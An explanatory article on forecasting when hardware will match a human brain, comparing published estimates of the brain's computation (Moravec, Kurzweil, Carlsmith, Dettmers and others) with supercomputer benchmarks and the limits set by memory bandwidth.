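# When will hardware match one human brain? Forecasts from computation and from bandwidth

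## What does it mean for hardware to match one human brain?

Since the 1980s, people have tried to forecast the year in which a computer's hardware will match one human brain. The best-known attempts come from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and most later ones follow the same pattern. The forecaster estimates how much computing a brain does, looks up how much computers of the time can do, and calculates how many years of hardware growth it would take to close the gap.

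In these forecasts, hardware matches one human brain if it could run, in real time, whatever computation the brain carries out, given the right program. This target is narrower than AI as clever as a person because it takes the software as given. *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), from the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, defines the two separately. Hardware is "human-level" when it performs as many computations as a brain at no greater cost, and software is human-level when it uses hardware as efficiently as a brain does. A machine with a tenth of the required speed might still run the program, but it would take ten times as long and so miss the real-time requirement.

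### Which machine, and running what?

Two forecasters can agree on all the facts about brains and chips and still predict dates decades apart, because they have different machines or different tasks in mind.

Some forecasts ask when the fastest computer in the world will match a brain. Others ask when hardware that matches a brain will cost no more than a human worker, which AI Impacts puts at about $2.6 million, based on roughly $100 an hour over the three years or so that computing hardware lasts. These standards were far apart in 2020. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives prices for both kinds of hardware that year. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second, such as additions or multiplications of numbers in a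 format like scientific notation). A V100, a data-centre chip that cost about $10,000, performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s. So $2.6 million would have bought 260 chips and at most 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about a fifteenth of Fugaku's performance. If the performance available at a given price doubles every two years, closing a gap of that size takes about eight years. This calculation favours the chips because it leaves out the cost of cabling, buildings and electricity.

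Forecasters usually take the "fastest in the world" from the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers that includes only machines whose owners submit a score. Owners of the largest AI data centres mostly do not, so the fastest machine on the list may not be the fastest in the world. In November 2026, LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, held first place with 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Only 27 of the 500 systems on that list were new, the fewest since the list began. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) and ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) both attribute this to new hardware going to AI data centres instead.

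The answer depends at least as much on whether the hardware has to run a mind or train one. Running a mind means doing one second of its computation every second. Training one means producing its software by running the system over and over while adjusting it, which takes far more computing in total. Carlsmith's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program by the AI company DeepMind, which trained on about 5 million games, while a match takes only one. The classic forecasts are about running a mind, so we can infer little from them about when anyone could afford to train one.

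We also have to decide what counts as doing what the brain does. One approach copies the mechanism by modeling neurons and their connections in enough detail that the model performs as the original would. The difficulty is deciding how much detail is enough. Carlsmith includes whatever affects the signals that cells send to each other and omits or summarizes the rest, which takes much less computation than simulating the chemistry. The other approach matches only the function. It starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do at least roughly, such as the first stage of vision in the retina, then counts the computation they need and scales it up to the whole brain.

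Carlsmith doubts that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" is a well-posed quantity, and this seems right. He compares it to asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge. Nobody can answer that, but one can work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge across the same river. Similarly, he estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, and he does not rule out that a better design could use fewer.

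### Arithmetic, storage and moving data

FLOP/s measures only how fast a computer does arithmetic. Performance also depends on memory capacity, the number of bytes a machine can hold ready for use, and memory bandwidth, the bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. When a task is too large for one chip, several chips must share it and exchange intermediate results. The speed of that exchange is limited by interconnect bandwidth, the bytes per second that chips in one machine can send to each other. If the arithmetic units are already idle while they wait for data, adding more of them doesn't make the computation faster.

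A machine could easily have enough memory capacity for everything a brain stores but too little bandwidth to read it fast enough. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists an ordinary memory module that holds 64 gigabytes and delivers 51 gigabytes per second. A stack of the costlier memory that sits beside AI chips holds only 48 gigabytes but delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second. A flash card holds 4,096 gigabytes and delivers 4 gigabytes per second.

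Slow memory can leave a processor's arithmetic units idle most of the time. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives round figures for an ordinary processor of about 10^12 FLOP/s of arithmetic and about 50 gigabytes per second from main memory. At those rates, the processor must do 20 operations on every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, consists mostly of stored numbers called weights and writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An ordinary "dense" model uses essentially all of its weights for each token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the weights of one dense model, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, at 140 gigabytes. At one multiplication and one addition per weight, the processor would take 0.14 seconds to do the arithmetic for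 a token and 2.8 seconds to fetch the weights. Its arithmetic units would be busy 5% of the time, and a processor with ten times the FLOP/s would write no faster.

Engineers put this in a rule called the roofline model, which Patel and Singh state as

achievable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

The last term, also called arithmetic intensity, is a property of the program. In the example it is one operation per byte, so the program can run at no more than 50 billion FLOP/s, even if the chip's rated speed is higher.

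Measurements also show this effect. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, timed two language models of about the same size on the same Intel processor. BERT-Base takes in a whole passage at once, while GPT-2 produces its text token by token. The total arithmetic was largely the same, but GPT-2 took far longer because it had to read its weights again for every token. The effect also occurs in data-centre GPUs, the specialized chips that run most AI. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts the use of their arithmetic units at single-digit percentages while they generate text.

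One remedy is batching, in which the machine serves many requests at once and uses each read of the weights for all of them. Running twenty requests together would bring the processor above close to balance, but not all the way, because each conversation also has its own working data that the others cannot share. Batching is an awkward remedy for brain forecasts because it helps someone who wants to run twenty copies of a mind much more than someone who wants to run one.

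Splitting the work over many chips also helps, since every chip adds its own memory and bandwidth. But the chips must then exchange results, and Gholami and colleagues note that moving data between accelerators is slower and less efficient than moving it within one. Ma and Patterson add that when messages are small and frequent, the delay before each one arrives matters more than the bytes per second. A brain simulation split across thousands of chips would plausibly send many small messages, though this depends on how the program is written, and no such program exists.

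### Three benchmarks

Peak figures come from a machine's specification sheet. Its owners measure what it actually achieves by running a benchmark, which is a standard timed problem. Three benchmarks appear often in brain forecasts.

The TOP500 ranks machines by their scores on High Performance Linpack (HPL), which has them solve a dense system of linear equations, in which practically every unknown appears in every equation. For a problem of size N, the arithmetic grows as N³ and the data traffic only as N², so doubling N multiplies the arithmetic by eight and the traffic by four. Owners may choose N, so they can make the problem large enough that each number fetched is used in many operations and the score depends almost entirely on arithmetic speed. According to TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark*, HPL requires full 64-bit precision. This is one reason not to mix HPL scores with the FLOP/s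 that chip makers advertise for AI, which count faster operations on numbers with fewer digits. The same page also notes that no single number can reflect a system's overall performance.

High Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) also solves linear equations, but sparse ones, in which each equation involves only about 25 unknowns. Arithmetic and data traffic both grow in proportion to N, so a bigger problem does not reduce the data moved per operation, and the score depends heavily on memory bandwidth. Delays in memory and communication between processors also affect the score. HPCG's rules require a problem that fills at least a quarter of main memory, so that it cannot fit in the small, fast stores on the chip. HPCG's developers describe the two benchmarks as bookends, with HPL as an optimistic target for real applications and HPCG as something like a floor for many of them.

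The bookends stand a long way apart. These scores come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), in petaflop/s (10^15 FLOP/s), with the ratio worked out from them:

| Machine | HPL | HPCG | HPL ÷ HPCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 22.0 | 100 |
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 17.4 | 104 |
| Aurora (US) | 1,012 | 5.6 | 180 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 16.0 | 28 |

El Capitan is four times as fast as Fugaku on the HPL benchmark but only 9% faster on HPCG. It is therefore a much bigger step towards matching a brain if a brain-like program would resemble HPL than if it would resemble HPCG.

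Graph500 uses almost no floating-point arithmetic. The machine builds a huge random network of points and links, picks a starting point, and follows links outward until it has found everything it can reach. The score is in traversed edges per second (TEPS), which *Graph 500 Benchmark 1 ("Search")* (Bader, Berry and colleagues, 2010) defines as the number of links in the part of the network that the search covers, divided by the time it takes. The current specification, *Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)* (Bader, Berry and colleagues, 2017), shuffles the links so that neighbours in the network are not neighbours in memory. The machine needs the result of each read to determine where to read next, so memory access and the connections between processors limit its speed. The rules also forbid running several searches at once. Following links from point to point seems much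 more like signals passing between neurons than solving equations does, and AI Impacts uses TEPS as a stand-in for the brain's computing for this sort of reason. The analogy is limited, because the benchmark visits each point once and computes almost nothing there.

### From a gap to a date

Nearly every forecast rests on one formula:

years = doubling time × log2(threshold / baseline).

The threshold is the capability the forecaster treats as equal to one brain, the baseline is the capability of the starting machine, and the doubling time is the number of years capability takes to double. The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed to get from the baseline to the threshold. If the threshold is 1,000 times the baseline, that takes about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024), or 20 years at two years per doubling. If the baseline is already above the threshold, the logarithm is negative and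 the formula gives a date in the past.

AI Impacts expresses this as T = log_R(H/C), where T is the number of years until hardware matches the brain, H is the brain's figure, C is current hardware's figure, and R is the factor by which hardware improves each year. An R of 1.41 corresponds to a doubling every two years. AI Impacts measures H and C per dollar, so its formula estimates when matching hardware will be affordable. With totals for the largest machine, the same formula estimates when the largest machine will match the brain.

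The forecast is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the threshold. If the threshold is ten times too low, correcting it adds only 3.3 doublings, or under seven years at the two-year pace. The doubling time multiplies the total number of doublings, so if it is three years instead of two, the toy forecast slips from 20 years to 30. The formula also assumes steady exponential growth throughout, which is a bigger assumption over longer periods.

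A compute-only forecast puts FLOP/s in every slot. Bandwidth can enter through any of them:

- **The threshold.** The forecaster states the brain's needs in bytes per second or in TEPS, and measures the machine in the same unit.
- **The baseline.** The threshold stays in FLOP/s, but the count starts from what the machine achieves when data movement holds it back. Starting from an HPCG score a hundred times below the HPL score adds 6.6 doublings, about 13 years in the toy case.
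- **The growth rate.** Bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic, so a forecaster may use a longer doubling time.

Together, the lower baseline and a three-year doubling time lengthen the toy forecast from 20 years to about 50, without any change in the assumptions about the brain.

It seems cleanest to include memory bandwidth in the threshold for matching a brain. A forecaster can then compute one date for arithmetic and another for bandwidth, and take the later, since a machine short of either cannot run the program in real time. Using an HPCG score as the baseline instead assumes that a brain program would use memory roughly as HPCG does, which might be true but needs an argument. It also risks double counting, because a forecaster who has already raised the FLOP/s threshold to allow for idle arithmetic units would count the same shortage twice.

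## How much computation would it take?

AI Impacts (2015) collected published estimates of the FLOP/s needed to match a brain, which run from 10^12 to 10^28, and found some of them hard to believe. Most of the spread comes from disagreement over how much of the brain's machinery a program has to copy, and much of the rest comes from disagreement over how often the program has to update that copy.

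The human brain computes mostly with nerve cells, or neurons, and has about 86 billion of them. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse called a spike travels down its output fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse pushes the receiving neuron towards or away from firing, by an amount called the synaptic weight. Most synapses sit on dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron collects its inputs. Carlsmith (2020) estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

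### Scaling up from a part

In 1988 Hans Moravec avoided the question of detail by matching only the function of the retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye. He assumed that its function was to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do the same with 10^9 calculations per second. He then multiplied by about 10^5 to scale from a retina to a whole brain, which gave 10^14 calculations per second.

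The retina does more than Moravec allowed for. Carlsmith points out that it also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. The multiplier for scaling from retina to brain is just as uncertain. It ranges from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's 10^9 for the retina could give anything from 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. The retina may also be unrepresentative, because it is more specialized than most of the brain and less able to change with experience.

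Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict what the retina sends to the brain, and these predict better than older models on natural images. Carlsmith estimates that a network covering the whole retina would use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The same multipliers give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. He is very unsure of these figures, since they depend on the size of the image and on how the networks would scale to the retina's million output cells. They also reflect only one design, which may use far more computation than the task needs.

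Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for the visual cortex, the region that begins to process the retina's signals. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognize about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, he multiplies this by 100 to account for the ways the network falls short of human vision, which gives 10^12 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1–10% of the brain's neurons, and he assumes that 1% of its capacity is used for this kind of task. The 10^12 FLOP/s therefore covers between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain, so the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

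Other guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, and he calls his inputs "very made-up". Still, only fairly extreme guesses give results far above 10^17, and he treats this as weak evidence that the true requirement isn't far above it either. AI Impacts reports that Eric Drexler compared several narrow AI systems with the brain regions that do similar work and put the brain's basic capacity below 10^15.

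### Counting signals at the synapses

Ray Kurzweil's best-known figure, 10^16, comes from a count of signals. In 2005 he assumed 10^11 neurons with 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 connections in all. A connection takes about five milliseconds to reset, so it can carry at most 200 signals a second. Together, the connections can carry at most 2 × 10^16 signals a second, which he gave as about 10^16.

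Carlsmith lists another of Kurzweil's estimates, based on a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. The simulation needed 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron, which scales to 10^15 for the whole brain. Kurzweil's upper bound for simulating a particular person's personality was 10^19 calculations per second. It allows 1,000 calculations for each signal, to cover interactions between inputs on a dendrite.

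The weak point in the 10^16 estimate is the firing rate. Neurons that can fire 200 times a second rarely do, because each spike uses energy. Carlsmith cites a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie's estimate for the cortex was 0.16 per second. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1. At that rate, Kurzweil's 10^14 connections would carry only 10^13 to 10^14 signals per second.

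Carlsmith's preferred approach, which he calls the mechanistic method, begins with the same kind of count:

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses per second.

In the simplest model, each spike arriving at a synapse takes one operation, which adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. He guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, since most estimates of the precision of synapses and voltages are below 8 bits. His high-end figure is 100 operations per arrival, partly because a single addition ignores how the effect of a real spike rises and fades over some milliseconds. Simulating the synapses therefore takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

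The program also has to work out when each neuron fires, which can take about as much computation as the synapses do. There are at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, but a spike reaches a given synapse once a second or less, while the program may have to update each neuron's voltage a thousand times a second. A simple model of a neuron takes 5 to 13 operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged atoms through the cell's membrane, takes about 1,200, or roughly 10^6 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons that is 10^17 FLOP/s, though Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think so much detail unnecessary. His range for computing when neurons fire is 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

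That leaves learning and the brain's less familiar signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells. Carlsmith is less sure about learning, but thinks various models of it fit within the same range, partly because some processes are slow. The other signals are mostly slower, less precise or less common than spikes, so they could add little to the total even if they matter a great deal to how a brain works.

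### How much detail does a copy need?

In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to emulate a brain, which means reproducing its internal processes as well as its behaviour. For each of several levels of detail, they estimated how many things a program would have to track, how many operations each would need per time step, and how many steps there would be per second, then multiplied the three numbers. Their results range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules.

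Three levels seemed most plausible to the participants in a workshop they held:

- 10^18 FLOP/s for a spiking neural network, in which the program tracks neurons, synapses and spikes.
- 10^22 for electrophysiology, in which it also tracks voltages and currents in the separate parts of each cell.
- 10^25 for the metabolome, in which it adds the concentrations of chemicals inside and around the cells.

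The workshop poll was informal, and Carlsmith suspects the attendees were far from a random sample. He also found an apparent error in the lowest figure. Tracking 10^15 things, with ten operations each and 1,000 steps per second, would take 10^19 operations per second, not 10^18.

Even the spiking network needs a thousand times more computation than Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 operations per second, although both describe neurons that exchange spikes. Much of the gap comes from how often the program updates synapses. A program that updates 10^15 synapses every millisecond does 10^18 updates per second, before counting the operations in each, whereas one that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives does at most 10^15. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues at IBM used the second method for synapses in 2009, while still updating the neurons at every step. They still estimated that a real-time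 human brain would need more than 10^18 operations per second, so updating synapses only when spikes arrive doesn't guarantee an estimate near Carlsmith's.

Dendrites are probably the biggest uncertainty in working out when neurons fire. In simple models they only pass inputs to the cell body, but real dendrites can produce their own spikes. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave one argument that modeling this takes little extra computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Summing them takes 1,000 operations, and turning the sum into an output takes perhaps ten more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each of which sums 100 inputs and processes the result before passing it on, the total rises only to 1,120. Because a dendrite is a tree, it cannot have more of these branch points than inputs, which on these figures limits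 the increase to about elevenfold.

The argument holds for a program that already handles every input at every time step. But if the program handles only arriving spikes, calculating 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron every millisecond could multiply the total computation by 100 or 1,000.

The main evidence for a much higher figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained a neural network to reproduce a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex. The network needed seven layers with 128 channels each. Carlsmith counts about 10 million multiply-and-add steps in this network for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. A far smaller network was enough when the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, so that receptor's behavior seems to cause most of the difficulty.

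Carlsmith takes the result seriously but doesn't rely on it. The researchers thought a smaller network would probably be enough, and they were predicting the neuron's voltage and individual spikes very precisely, which may be more precision than the neuron's function requires. Neither does the result show that a neuron can do whatever the network can do, just as needing a supercomputer to predict a hurricane wouldn't mean the hurricane could be used as a supercomputer.

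### The dispute over 10^21

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist, arrived at almost the same number in 2015 by another route. He argued that Kurzweil's figure rested on outdated neuroscience, especially in its neglect of spikes in the dendrites. In his view a single neuron resembles a small convolutional network, the type of neural network long used for recognizing images, which combines each input with its neighbours in space and time. His calculation is

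8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

The factors stand for the following:

- 8.6 × 10^10 is the number of neurons.
- 200 is the number of time steps per second.
- 10,000 × 5 is the number of synapses on a neuron, with the five most recent time steps for each.
- 5 × 50 × 5 is five branches on each of 50 dendrites, again with five recent time steps.

The last two brackets multiply to 62.5 million operations per neuron per step, or 1.25 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron at 200 steps a second. This is close to the computation the seven-layer network needs, but the agreement is weak evidence for either figure. The network's figure is the amount of computation researchers needed to imitate a simulated cell, while Dettmers's depends on which quantities he chose to multiply.

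Some of his inputs also look high. Fifty dendrites per neuron would mean 4.3 trillion in the brain, but he puts the actual total at about 300 billion, fewer than four per neuron. He chose five time steps because people take about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognize an object reliably, or 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video. But at 200 steps per second, five steps last only 25 milliseconds.

Dettmers calls 10^21 a lower bound because his formula leaves out many processes in the brain. It covers a neuron's response to its inputs but not learning, since nobody knows how the brain learns. It also omits signals that travel back from the cell body into the dendrites and signal reflection in the output fibre, which he thinks might together almost double the total. Nor does it include direct electrical connections between neurons, changes in proteins and gene activity, or the brain's non-neuronal cells.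 In response to the argument that better algorithms might do the same work with less computation, he says that evolution has been optimizing the brain, which uses a lot of energy, for hundreds of millions of years.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepted in 2021 that running a brain might take a lot of computation, but he rejected multiplying synapses by branches. The multiplication implies a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, but most synapses are far from most branches, and a distant branch needs at most a summary of what happened elsewhere on the neuron. A program could process the synapses and then combine the results branch by branch, so the two operation counts should be added. With Dettmers's numbers, 10,000 synapses and 250 branches, the total would be about 10,250 operations, compared with 2.5 million under Dettmers's formula.

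Byrnes makes a similar point about time. Dettmers pairs each of five recent moments at a synapse with each of five at a branch, which multiplies the work by 25. A program could instead store the neuron's current state and update it with the new inputs at each step, as simulations of physical systems commonly do. This reduces the factor of 25 to about one. Most synapses are also silent at any given step and need no work, which reduces the total by roughly another factor of ten.

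Together these changes give Byrnes a figure about 50,000 times lower than Dettmers's. He meant only to show that the case for 10^21 fails, and he asks readers not to treat the result as his own estimate of what a brain needs. He deferred to Carlsmith for that estimate. In December 2025 he added a note saying that he no longer endorsed many details in the opening of his piece, but was more confident than ever in this part.

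Byrnes seems clearly right about the multiplication. Amodei's tree has the same structure, and there the branches add about a tenth to the computation. Byrnes's reply to the list of omissions is weaker. He thinks one can build a system that works like a brain without understanding or copying all its biology, but he admits that this is intuition and not a rigorous argument. So the processes that Dettmers left out could still raise the requirement. But even a correct count of them would not establish a minimum, because there could be another way to do the same calculation with less computation.

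### What 20 watts can pay for

The brain's energy use provides a check that doesn't depend on assumptions about dendrites. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and ordinary computers erase bits whenever they do arithmetic. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer with that much power could do about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased only one bit. The limit falls to about 10^21 for 8-bit operations and to about 10^19 for current multiplier designs.

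These are not strict ceilings on the FLOP/s a computer would need. The brain may do nothing that resembles a FLOP, and in theory a machine can carry out long calculations while erasing very few bits. Several experts still told Carlsmith they were confident that the brain's requirement is far below the limit, though not all agreed. Dettmers's supposed minimum is almost exactly at the limit for 8-bit operations. If the brain did the equivalent of 10^21 separate operations each second, it would be about as efficient as physics allows, which is hard to believe because its cells must also use energy to stay alive.

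Carlsmith also sketches a method based on how fast the brain moves signals, but he gives most weight to the mechanistic method. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and he sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These probabilities are his own judgments. He trained in philosophy, and although he consulted more than 30 experts, he warns that the ones he reached may have leaned towards low figures.

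He also finds the arguments for a figure below his range of 10^13 to 10^17 stronger than those for a figure above it. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a program might not need to model each one, and evolution never had the chance to redesign the brain from scratch. He adds that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that any less would be too little.

Neuroscience cannot yet settle the question. Scientists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations, and a lack of FLOP/s does not seem to be the main obstacle. The gap between 10^15 and 10^21 FLOP/s is largely due to experts starting from different places. Some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for proof that more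 detail matters, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for proof that any of it can be left out. Neither side can yet give the proof the other asks for.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not closed that gap. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) still describe the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs as unresolved. Several recent figures are adjustments of older ones. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. The result is 10^24 FLOP per year, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, with an uncertainty of two orders of magnitude either way. The increase makes sense as an allowance for software that is worse than the brain's, but it isn't new evidence about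 the brain.

In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) uses 10^16 and says that published estimates range from 10^15 to 10^17. He attributes this hundredfold range to differences in what researchers count. Counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the low end, and including processing in the dendrites and slower chemical signalling raises the estimate.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher estimate, 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The range matches 86 billion neurons each doing 1,000 to 10,000 operations, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. Neurons can't physically fire faster than that, so the estimate relies on a stronger version of Kurzweil's assumption, and Lennie's energy calculation counts against it even more. The paper also gives a figure of 6.24 × 10^18.

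Actual simulations provide another kind of evidence. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a model of a mouse's whole cortex, with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, that ran on the Fugaku supercomputer at an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 8 × 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is between Sandberg and Bostrom's two lower levels. If the simulated cortex ran slower than a living one, a real-time simulation would need proportionally more. This figure is based on one detailed model, though, and is little evidence of whether a brain's abilities depend on that much detail. Another group has simulated 86 billion simpler neurons on 14,012 GPUs, but with 47.8 trillion synapses, about half of Carlsmith's lowest estimate for a real brain.

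A threshold of 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP/s seems the most reasonable for hardware that can do what a brain does. For simulating every neuron and synapse, the threshold should be 10^18 or more. A threshold of 10^21 is useful as a pessimistic case, but the arguments for treating it as a minimum fail. The units in the table below are only roughly comparable, because Moravec and Kurzweil counted "calculations", Carlsmith means 8-bit operations, and the 2025 neuromorphic estimate uses 64-bit operations.

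| Threshold (FLOP/s) | Source | What it models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^14 | Moravec | Edge and motion detection in the retina, scaled up to the brain |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, best guess | Spikes at synapses and the firing of neurons, in enough detail to perform the brain's tasks |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil | 10^14 connections, each carrying 200 signals a second |
| 3 × 10^16 | *GATE* | Carlsmith's figure, raised because the brain is efficient |
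| 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 | *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | Every neuron firing at its physical maximum |
| 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom | A network of spiking neurons |
| 1.075 × 10^21 | Dettmers | Each neuron as a small convolutional network, with synapses multiplied by branches |
| 2 × 10^21 | Carlsmith, from Beniaguev and colleagues | A seven-layer neural network for each neuron |
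| 10^22 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Voltages and currents within each cell |
| 10^25 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Chemical concentrations as well |

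## How much memory and bandwidth would it take?

A machine that performs 10^15 FLOP/s would still fall short of a brain if it couldn't store the strengths of 10^14 synapses or fetch them in time. Forecasters have paid much less attention to memory and bandwidth than to FLOP/s, even though the signals that pass between neurons are easier to count than whatever operations neurons perform.

### Counting the brain's traffic

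AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) treats the brain as a network in which neurons are the points and synapses are the links. A spike that crosses a synapse traverses one link, so the brain's total has the same form as a Graph500 score:

(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

This is nearly the same as Carlsmith's count of spikes arriving at synapses, but AI Impacts compares it directly with computers instead of converting it into operations. In November 2014, Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had the best Graph500 score, at 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. That was already within the brain's range, though the top of the range was 28 times as high.

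AI Impacts suspects that communication is a bottleneck for brains. It estimates that communication uses at least 10% of the brain's energy, and has the impression that the fibres that carry spikes make up a substantial part of the brain's mass. If extra communication were worth little, natural selection would presumably have favoured brains that devoted less energy and mass to it. AI Impacts acknowledges that a computer of a different design could have a different bottleneck.

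The estimate leaves out communication inside neurons, such as signals along dendrites, so it may be too low. It also uses the average firing rate of neurons as the average for synapses, which would be wrong if the fastest-firing neurons have unusually many or unusually few synapses. Finally, it assumes that a spike carries about as much information as one step of a Graph500 search. A spike could carry more, since its exact timing may matter, but doubling the number of possible moments to fire would add only one bit per spike. One of the page's authors expected the error from this to be less than a factor of two.

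The two kinds of network also differ in size and in the number of links per point. The largest Graph500 network of 2014 had 2.2 × 10^12 points with about 32 links each, while the brain has about 10^11 neurons with 3,600 to 6,400 connections each. Each link has two ends, so the benchmark network had about 3.5 × 10^13 links, between a fifth and a ninth of the brain's total. AI Impacts expects these differences to matter little, because it thinks the computing needed for a search grows with the number of links times the logarithm of that number. By that rule, each link in a brain-sized network would take at most about 7% more computing. But the rule covers only the search, and the larger network also has to fit in the machine's memory. A TEPS score on a smaller network doesn't show whether it would.

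AI Impacts treats its figure as a lower bound on the communication a computer would need to simulate a brain's neurons, connections and spikes. That seems right for such a simulation, but a program that matched the brain's abilities without tracking every synapse might need less.

### From traffic to FLOP/s

Carlsmith also considers estimating how much the brain computes from how much its neurons communicate, which he calls the communication method. It builds on rough estimates from Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Christiano assumes that a spike carries about 10 bits. He estimates short-distance communication, in which each neuron can reach about 10 million neighbours, at 10^11 bytes per second, roughly what 10^11 neurons would send if each fired once a second. He estimates long-distance communication across the brain at 10^9 bytes per second.

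A single V100 chip moves about 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory, 10 times the brain's figure, and 3 × 10^11 to and from other chips, 300 times the brain's figure. Christiano argues that if we know only that two computers are comparable on one measure, the best guess is that they are comparable on others too. The V100 performs 10^14 FLOP/s, so by this argument the brain would perform about that or less.

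The same reasoning gives a result thousands of times different if it starts from memory instead of bandwidth. One study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, so he allows one byte per synapse. A V100 holds 30 gigabytes, so 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would fill roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Together, those chips perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts has its own estimate, which Carlsmith also reports. Eight leading supercomputers performed a fairly steady 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But that ratio reflects what engineers chose to build, and it has changed over time.

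Carlsmith gives these estimates little weight, which seems right. The method may be more useful as an objection to very high figures. A brain that did the equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s with so little communication would work better if it used some of the energy and volume it devotes to computation to move signals instead.

Christiano's 10^11 bytes per second is also easy to misread as the bandwidth a computer would need. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations*, a 2022 paper on supercomputer networks, gives a similar figure for exchanging information between 86 billion neurons, at over one terabit per second, or a little more than 10^11 bytes. These figures appear to count each spike once, when a neuron sends it, whereas TEPS count it at each of the thousand or more synapses it reaches.

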